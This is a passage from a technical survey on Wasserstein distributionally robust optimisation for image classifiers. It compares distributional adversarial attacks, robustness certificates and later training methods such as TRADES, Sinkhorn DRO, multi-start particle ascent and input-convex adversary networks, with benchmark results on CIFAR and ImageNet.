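Le and colleagues looked for the same effect in trained CIFAR-10 networks, using the worst cases their attack could find. They compared one network with eight others on the test set. One of the eight had both a higher accuracy under attack and a higher cross-entropy than the reference network, for orders 1, 2 and ∞. They could produce the reversal in all eight pairs only by reducing the dataset to a single image chosen for each pair. On realistic data, the two measures thus seem to agree more often than the theorem might suggest.

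### An attack on the error rate itself

W-PGD moves each image as a whole, and any budget it uses on an image that doesn't reach the boundary is wasted. Suppose two images lie 1.2 and 3 from the nearest error, with p = 2 and r = 1. If their gradients are equal, W-PGD moves both by 1 and causes no errors. An adversary could instead use 1.44 of the total budget of 2 to move the nearer image across the boundary, and the rest to move 6% of the other image's probability across, for an error rate of 53%.

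Le and colleagues therefore separate the search for errors from the division of the budget. For each correctly classified image, they select the wrong labels with the highest scores (3 for CIFAR-10, 5 for CIFAR-100 and 10 for ImageNet). For each of these labels, they take up to 16 steps of length r/4 in the direction that most raises its score relative to the correct label's. When a step first produces an error, they halve the interval between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times, which locates the boundary along that step to within r/1024. They keep the nearest error found for any of the labels.

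A linear programme then calculates how much of each image's probability to move to its candidate points. For the error rate, the solution follows Ho-Nguyen and Wright's rule of moving the images closest to an error first, but uses the distances found by the search instead of the true ones. The resulting distribution is always within the budget, so its error rate is a valid lower bound on the worst case, even if the search is poor. The same programme can use points from any other attack. For other attacks, Le and colleagues ran the attack at radii r and 4r and again halved the interval between the original image and any error found.

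The table shows the accuracy of one ResNet-18 network per dataset. The radius limits the largest pixel change to 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | No attack | AutoAttack, pointwise | W-PGD, order 2 | W-PGD points with the linear programme, order 2 | New search with the linear programme, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59% | 55.54% | 46.71% | 31.42% | 25.19% |
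| CIFAR-100 | 65.45% | 27.68% | 14.52% | 8.14% | 4.09% |
| ImageNet | 52.92% | 25.26% | 15.26% | 8.29% | 2.65% |

On CIFAR-10, the better use of W-PGD's points accounts for about 15 percentage points of the 22-point gap in accuracy between W-PGD and the new attack. Part of that gain comes from the extra candidate points rather than from the division of the budget. In a separate test, adding the points found by halving lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the attack, the dataset and the order.

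Across all 18 networks tested, the new search gave the lowest accuracy at order 2. Accuracy averaged 29.5% for ten CIFAR-10 networks, 9.1% for four CIFAR-100 networks and 17.7% for four ImageNet networks. These averages were 4 to 7 percentage points below the best of the other attacks used in the same way. The search is less suited to the pointwise adversary, where it reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network in the table to 58.54%, compared with 55.54% for AutoAttack.

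For order 1, the attack reduced accuracy on that CIFAR-10 network to 12.89%. The linear programme with W-PGD's points reduced accuracy to 0.00% for the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks in the table. Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so these two results are the worst case, up to rounding.

### How far apart the bounds remain

For the CIFAR-10 network at order 2, the attack proves that the worst-case accuracy is at most 25.19%. None of the upper bounds on loss or error in this section proves that this accuracy is above zero. Chu has not published a certificate for such a network, and the layer-by-layer score would give little more than a product of Lipschitz constants. Smoothing would require a different, randomised classifier. Changing every pixel by 8/255 can also move these images a Euclidean distance of 1.74, and at that distance the smoothing guarantee with σ = 0.5 subtracts 92 percentage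 points.

The gap is narrower for small Euclidean shifts. If a network kept 75% accuracy under noise with σ = 0.5, smoothing would guarantee an accuracy of about 37% at r = 1/2. The RobustBench networks trained against Euclidean attacks keep 61.69% on average under W-PGD at the same radius. These are different classifiers, and Le and colleagues' results suggest that a better attack would lower the 61.69%, but the gap of roughly 25 percentage points is a reasonable guide to the remaining uncertainty about worst-case accuracy.

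One could get closer by combining the distances at which an attack finds errors with the distances that single-input certificates prove safe. The rule of moving the nearest images first gives a lower bound on the worst-case error when applied to the attack's distances, and an upper bound when applied to the certified ones. In the earlier example with uniformly spread distances, the true worst-case error was 19% at a budget of 0.0045. If the attack's distances were all 20% too long and the certified distances were half the true ones, the bounds would be 18.2% and 22.7%. They are this close because, for uniformly spread distances, the added error is inversely proportional to the square root of the distance scale. The gap widens if many images lie at nearly the same distance from the boundary, since a small error in that distance then determines whether the budget can move most of them or only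 a few.

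## Later training methods

The training procedure of Sinha and colleagues fixes the penalty γ on perturbations, measures their size by changes to pixels, and searches for a harmful perturbation of each example separately. Later researchers have changed each of these choices, mostly to train against stronger adversaries. With a neural network, a stronger adversary usually makes the inner search non-concave, so the upper bound on worst-case loss no longer holds.

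### Optimising the penalty together with the parameters

Users normally want robustness to a given budget ρ, but with a fixed penalty they learn the budget only after training. In *Optimal Transport Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Blanchet, Murthy and Zhang (2018) solve the problem for a given ρ when the loss is a convex function of a single score ⟨θ, x⟩, as in linear and logistic regression. Their transport cost is a squared distance that can weight some directions more heavily than others, with weights that vary from point to point. In their portfolio example, the transport cost of moving an asset's return is lower when option prices imply that the return will be volatile.

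With such a loss, the adversary gains only by changing the score. If the cost is the ordinary squared distance, changing the score by s costs at least s²/‖θ‖², so the search over a whole input becomes a search over one number:

φ_γ(θ; x₀) = sup over s of { ℓ(⟨θ, x₀⟩ + s) − γs²/‖θ‖² }.

Each training step draws one example, finds the best s, and updates both θ and γ. The derivative of the dual objective with respect to γ is ρ minus the transport cost for that example, so gradient descent raises the penalty γ when the transport cost exceeds ρ and lowers it when the cost is below ρ.

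Blanchet and colleagues write the penalty γ as λ/√ρ, where ρ is the budget, and optimise λ instead of γ. The gradient-norm approximation explains why. For a small budget, the worst-case loss exceeds the ordinary loss by about G√ρ, where G is the root mean square of the gradient norms. The best γ is the derivative of the worst-case loss with respect to ρ, which is about G/(2√ρ), so dividing the budget by four doubles the best γ but leaves the best λ almost unchanged. Blanchet and colleagues suggest that the same scaling might help in choosing a fixed penalty for neural networks.

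They also prove that, for small budgets, robustness makes the training problem easier. Near its minimum, the dual objective is strongly convex in θ and λ together, with a constant proportional to √ρ, even where the ordinary average loss is flat in some directions. For example, take squared error and a single data point with x = (1, 0) and y = 1. The ordinary loss (1 − θ₁)² does not depend on θ₂ at all. The robust loss is

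(|1 − θ₁| + √ρ ‖θ‖)²,

which rises when θ₂ moves away from zero. At θ = (0.5, 0) and ρ = 0.01, its second derivative with respect to θ₂ is 0.22.

Strong convexity improves the guaranteed error after k steps from order 1/√k to order 1/k. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about ten times as many steps instead of a hundred. The theorem assumes that no permitted θ fits every example perfectly, but Blanchet and colleagues illustrate it with linear regression with fewer examples than parameters, where perfect fits usually exist. At the perfect fit θ = (1, 0) in the example above, the second derivative is only 2ρ, or 0.02.

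Their experiments use small synthetic datasets. In one, they trained an ordinary logistic classifier on 64 points in the plane, kept its boundary fixed, and raised the adversary's budget in steps from 0 to 1.1. The points moved in straight lines towards the wrong side of the boundary, and at the largest budget the classifier got more than half of them wrong.

The certificate remains fully valid for these models because the search over s is reliable. The dual objective therefore bounds the worst-case loss around the training sample at the budget the user chose. A guarantee around the population still requires one of the statistical bounds.

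In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning*, Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee (2026) keep the budget fixed while data arrive one at a time. After each observation, their algorithm computes a nearly worst-case distribution around the data so far and takes a single gradient step. In a simulated inventory problem with ρ = 0.01, the average excess over the best possible worst-case loss fell from 0.026 after 10 observations to 0.0000055 after 10,000. The method requires the loss to be a maximum of finitely many functions that are convex in the decision and concave in the data, which excludes neural networks.

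### Measuring distance in feature space

A network trained on one source of images often does worse on another, for instance when it has learned from printed digits and then meets photographs of house numbers. Such images can be far apart in pixels even if they show the same digit. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, therefore measure distance between the network's internal features. Write g(x) for the features of image x. With half the squared feature distance as the cost, the surrogate is

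sup over x of { ℓ(θ; (x, y₀)) − (γ/2)‖g(x) − g(x₀)‖² }.

Their procedure searches for images that are hard for the current model, adds them to the training set, trains the model further, and then searches again. WRM uses each perturbed image for one parameter update and then discards it.

Volpi and colleagues show that for classifiers with a softmax output (the usual way to turn scores into probabilities) the method acts as a regulariser that depends on the data. We can see how from the large-penalty approximation. Suppose the last layer gives label k the score ⟨w_k, g(x)⟩ and the probability p_k. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the features is

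Σₖ pₖwₖ − w_y,

and the surrogate adds the squared length of this vector, divided by 2γ, to the loss. The penalty pulls the weights of the correct label towards the average weights of the labels that the network considers likely. It nearly vanishes for confident correct predictions. Ridge and lasso penalties, by comparison, pull all weights towards zero whatever the data.

The method improved performance across several target domains that were unknown during training, both on digit recognition and on semantic segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel of a scene.

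This cost allows a certificate, even for ReLU networks. After training, one can replace the search over images with a search over all feature vectors, which can only raise the maximum because it adds feature vectors that belong to no image. As a function of the features, the cross-entropy has curvature at most ½‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the norm of the last layer's weight matrix, so the objective is strongly concave for any larger γ. The resulting bound is valid and easy to compute, but its budget is an average distance between this particular network's features, so it is a poor guarantee against tampering with pixels.

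### PGD training and TRADES as choices of cost

TRADES is a widely used variant of adversarial training from 2019. It trains on the sum of two losses, one for accuracy on the original image and one for stability under attack:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over permitted x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f(x) is the network's output, L is cross-entropy and β sets the weight on stability. The inner maximisation compares the outputs for the original and altered images, so it does not use the correct label.

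According to *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023), Bui and co-authors showed in 2022 that PGD training, TRADES and a related method called MART can each be written as a DRO problem with a suitable cost and loss. TRADES needs an extra step, because its loss depends on both the original image x and the altered image x′, while the duality theorem allows the loss to depend only on the destination. Birrell and Shen point out that the theorem applies if the original image is treated as part of the label and changing a label has infinite cost, since the adversary then cannot alter that copy of x.

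This view suggests using softer costs. Bui and co-authors replaced the pointwise adversary's hard limit δ with a cost that increases gradually with distance, so the adversary can choose an image just outside the ball if it is especially damaging. With δ = 0.1, a serious error at distance 0.11 has no effect on PGD training, but it can affect training with a soft cost. Birrell and Shen report that this change improved robustness in Bui and co-authors' experiments.

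*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* adds reweighting to these methods. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, training minimises

γρ + γ log( (1/n) Σᵢ exp(φ_γ(θ; zᵢ)/γ) )

over θ and γ. Differentiating with respect to θ gives each perturbed example a weight proportional to exp(φ_γ(θ; zᵢ)/γ). At γ = 1, an example with a surrogate of 2 counts 7.4 times as much as one with a surrogate of 0. Birrell and Shen report that the combination of reweighting and soft costs improved on PGD training, TRADES, MART and the soft costs alone.

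None of these methods provides a computable certificate for a deep network. If moves shorter than δ have zero transport cost, the penalised loss within that distance equals the original loss. No value of γ makes it concave there, so the search may miss the true maximum. Birrell and Shen's statistical guarantees for these costs apply to the exact surrogates and do not address this computational problem.

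### Replacing the worst point by a distribution

A search that ends at a single point can end at the wrong one. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) spreads the adversary's choice over many points by adding an entropy term to the transport cost, with weight ε. The surrogate becomes

γε log ∫ exp( (ℓ(θ; z) − γ c(z, z₀)) / (γε) ) dν(z),

where ν is a reference distribution, for example the uniform distribution over all images. Each example now moves to a random destination, with probability density proportional to the exponential in the formula. As ε falls to zero, the probability concentrates on the best destinations.

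Suppose there are only two possible destinations, equally likely under ν, with penalised losses of 1 and 0.9. The ordinary surrogate is 1. When γε = 0.1, the adversary chooses the destination with the higher penalised loss 73% of the time, and the smoothed surrogate is 0.962. When γε = 0.01, it chooses that destination almost always, and the smoothed surrogate is 0.993.

The smoothed surrogate is differentiable even when two destinations tie, but the integral is hard to compute. Estimating it from a few random points gives too low a value on average, because the logarithm is concave. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) handles the logarithm of an average by sampling at two levels. Its tests include logistic regression on CIFAR-10. The Sinkhorn model was about as accurate as ERM and an f-divergence method on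 unaltered images, and more accurate than both under fast-gradient and PGD perturbations. The researchers generated these perturbations when they initialised the model. If the perturbations did not adapt to the trained weights, this is a weaker test than attacking each classifier after training.

*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, 2025) works directly with the adversary's distributions instead of the dual formula. The method returns both the trained model and the worst-case distribution, which is useful for generating stress tests. Its analysis is meant to avoid the common assumption that the loss is bounded.

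Smoothing weakens the certificate even if one computes the integral exactly. When ν is a probability distribution, the smoothed surrogate never exceeds the ordinary one, so it bounds the worst case only over a smaller set than the Wasserstein ball. With a continuous ν, that set excludes every distribution concentrated on finitely many images, including any attacked test set.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) proposed a different method in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*. It learns a distribution of perturbations for each input inside a fixed ball, with no transport budget shared between inputs.

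### Sharing a budget across batches

A distributional adversary's budget covers the whole dataset, but a training program handles only a few hundred images at a time. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, found a way to divide one budget among these batches. They replace the pointwise adversary in TRADES by an adversary of order 2, which gives the objective

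E_P₀[L(f(X), Y)] + β · sup over plans of E[L(f(X), f(X′))],

where the root mean square distance between X and X′ is at most r. They set β = 6.

The inner step is a 20-step version of W-PGD, the attack that moves each image in proportion to its gradient. Before each batch, the program estimates the root mean square gradient norm Υ from a random tenth of the training images. If the same quantity for the batch is Υ_B, the batch receives the radius

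r_B = r · Υ_B/Υ.

With r = 8/255, a batch whose gradients are 1.5 times the usual size gets a radius of 12/255. Batches with smaller gradients get a smaller radius, and for a fixed network the mean squared radius is r². The attack uses the ReDLR loss, but the parameter update uses cross-entropy because ReDLR is constant on misclassified images, and the network still has to learn from them.

Dividing the budget in advance makes the attack weaker. On the original TRADES network, accuracy was 70.6% under a pointwise attack, 64.0% under the batch attack and 57.6% under W-PGD with the whole budget. (These figures are higher than the test accuracies below, presumably because they come from training images.) Compared with the pointwise attack, the batch attack lowered accuracy by about half as much as the full attack did. For the two networks trained on synthetic images, the batch attack was almost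 as strong as the full one.

Bai and colleagues used the method to fine-tune five CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench that already resisted pointwise attacks. They either reset and retrained the last layer or added a little noise to all the weights and retrained the whole network, for at most 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The table gives test accuracy before and after fine-tuning, for the setting they selected as best for each network. Both attacks have a radius of 8/255, measured by the largest change to any pixel.

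| Network and its original training data | No attack | Pointwise attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 2019, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92 → 83.71% | 57.05 → 59.99% | 42.99 → 50.53% |
| 2024 network, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44% | 60.14 → 62.12% | 43.76 → 53.42% |
| 2020 network, extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93% | 66.44 → 63.39% | 50.99 → 52.14% |
| 2023 network, synthetic images, 200 epochs | 92.16 → 88.88% | 70.92 → 68.71% | 53.16 → 58.02% |
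| 2023 network, synthetic images, 2,400 epochs | 92.44 → 91.45% | 70.62 → 69.19% | 52.14 → 55.93% |

Bai and colleagues claim in the abstract that fine-tuning maintains pointwise robustness. This holds for the two networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone, which gained 2 to 3 percentage points. The other three lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points, and for the 2020 network this loss exceeded its gain against the order-2 attack. Bai and colleagues attribute the losses to fine-tuning on far fewer images than the networks were originally trained on. They suggest training from scratch with both adversaries in the objective, which they did not try because of the computation involved.

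Some of the loss in accuracy without an attack and under the pointwise attack comes from selecting the setting with the highest order-2 accuracy. For the 2023 network trained for 200 epochs, a lower learning rate gave accuracies of 91.14% without an attack, 70.26% under the pointwise attack and 57.46% under the order-2 attack. This setting avoids most of those losses, and its order-2 accuracy is half a percentage point below the highest.

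The method provides no certificate because it relies on a first-order approximation and on attacks. The test attack is also closely related to the training attack. Le and colleagues' search lowered accuracy much further than W-PGD did on other CIFAR-10 networks, so the true worst-case accuracy after fine-tuning may be well below the figures in the last column.

### Reassigning the adversary's destinations

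All the searches described so far treat the examples independently, apart from a shared budget. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this makes the transport cost higher than necessary when the penalty is too small for the inner problem to be concave. The paper keeps Sinha and colleagues' penalty problem, with squared distance as the cost, but uses a moderate penalty.

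The argument starts with a case where the adversary moves two examples and swapping their destinations would shorten the total squared distance. The swap lowers the transport cost but leaves the set of altered examples, and therefore the expected loss, unchanged, so the original plan was not optimal. A plan that no such swap, among any number of examples, can improve is *cyclically monotone*, and every optimal plan has this property. If a plan is not cyclically monotone, its value falls short of the optimum by at least γ times the excess transport cost, which is called the *Monge gap*.

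Gradient ascent from each example can violate this condition. In a two-dimensional case with γ = 3, the loss has two peaks, with heights 200 and 500. Ascent from (−1, 1) stops at (2.17, 1.98) on the lower peak, while ascent from (1, −1) stops at (−3.96, −2.00) on the higher one. Swapping the destinations would reduce the total squared distance from about 36.6 to 28.0.

If the first point moves to the second point's destination instead, its loss minus the transport charge rises from about 126 to about 415. *Multi-start particle ascent* (MPA) therefore runs gradient ascent on a batch, lets every example switch to the best destination that any example in the batch has found, and repeats. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, if the baseline has positive density everywhere, MPA comes arbitrarily close to the true worst case as the batch grows, whatever the penalty. This is a result about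 the limit, and for images with thousands of pixels the batch might have to be impossibly large.

The exchange argument holds only within a class, because swapping the destinations of two points with different labels can change the loss. Suppose cats lie at 0 and dogs at 1 on a line, and the adversary moves the cats to 0.6 and the dogs to 0.4. Swapping the destinations would shorten the total distance moved, but it would also leave each animal closer to its own side and so reduce the loss. A single map for all classes could therefore exclude the best attack unless it also takes the label as input.

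### Learning the transport map

The second method in the same paper trains another neural network as the adversary. In one dimension, a cyclically monotone map is an increasing function, which is the derivative of a convex function. In higher dimensions, cyclically monotone maps are likewise gradients of convex functions (or subgradients at kinks). Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore use an *input-convex neural network* (ICNN), whose output ψ is a convex function of its input because the weights between its hidden layers are positive. The adversary sends z to ∇ψ(z). Each inner step adjusts the ICNN's weights to raise the average penalised loss over the batch, so one step changes the perturbations of all images together.

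For the main test, they took a ResNet-18 network trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and trained it for 50 more epochs with each method. The transport methods used a penalty of 30, and PGD training used a Euclidean radius of 0.5. The table shows accuracy without an attack, under AutoAttack at the same radius, and averaged over common corruptions such as blur and noise. Training time is relative to PGD training.

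| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 0.20% | 81.92% | not given |
| PGD training | 90.05% | 50.26% | 79.89% | 1 |
| Separate gradient ascent, as in WRM | 90.08% | 48.86% | 79.20% | 2.0 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00% | 49.61% | 79.41% | 9.5 |
| Unrestricted neural network as adversary | 89.46% | 44.27% | 77.26% | 16.8 |
| MPA | 91.39% | 54.47% | 83.23% | 5.5 |
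| ICNN | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.77% | 6.1 |

The ICNN gained almost 9 percentage points over separate gradient ascent under AutoAttack, and lost less accuracy on unaltered images. The comparison with an unrestricted network of the same depth and width is informative, since it suggests that the gain comes from the convex structure and not merely from learning a map. Smoothing with Sinkhorn DRO gained less than a point over separate ascent and took almost five times as long. (The paper states that only PGD training was faster than the ICNN, but its own table shows that separate ascent and MPA were faster as well.)

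The results are less favourable on CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, newly collected test sets for the same ten classes. The ICNN model had the highest accuracy among the robust methods, at 82.56% and 80.12%, but ordinary training reached 87.12% and 83.14%, so training against worst-case perturbations reduced accuracy under this natural change of data.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say that they did not aim to build a state-of-the-art training pipeline. Their accuracies are below those of the RobustBench networks that Bai and colleagues tested in 2023, which averaged 75.78% under AutoAttack at the same radius. The new methods could be combined with the extra data and regularisation used to train such networks, but the experiments do not show how much of the gain would remain.

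It is also unclear whether less wasted transport explains the improvement. The Monge gap of separate ascent was 0.0008, which at a penalty of 30 lowers the penalised loss by only 0.024. The improvement may come more from moving images to better destinations than from reaching those destinations with less transport. A small gap does not by itself indicate a strong adversary, since leaving every image unchanged gives a gap of zero.

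A second test involved balancing a pole on a cart. The adversary changed the pole's mass and length, whereas Sinha and colleagues had perturbed the state of the system after each step. The researchers trained each controller on a range of poles, then tested it in each environment over 1,000 trials of up to 1,000 steps. The ICNN controller kept the pole up longest on average in every environment, including those with a heavier pole, a shorter pole or stronger gravity than in training. MPA came second.

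Neither method yields a certificate. Any map that the adversary network learns is one possible attack, so its penalised loss is a lower bound on the true maximum, and training can stop at a model that a better map would fool. The small difference between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy, 0.4 percentage points for the ICNN model, is good evidence that the model's robustness to PGD is not merely due to masked gradients. It is not a bound, although the paper says that it "certifies" genuine robustness.

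Computation limits how far these methods scale. MPA compares every example in a batch with every destination, so doubling the batch size quadruples the number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues used only relatively small WideResNet models. With CIFAR-10, they sampled a tenth of the training data for every batch, and they note that even this would not be feasible with synthetic datasets of many millions of images.
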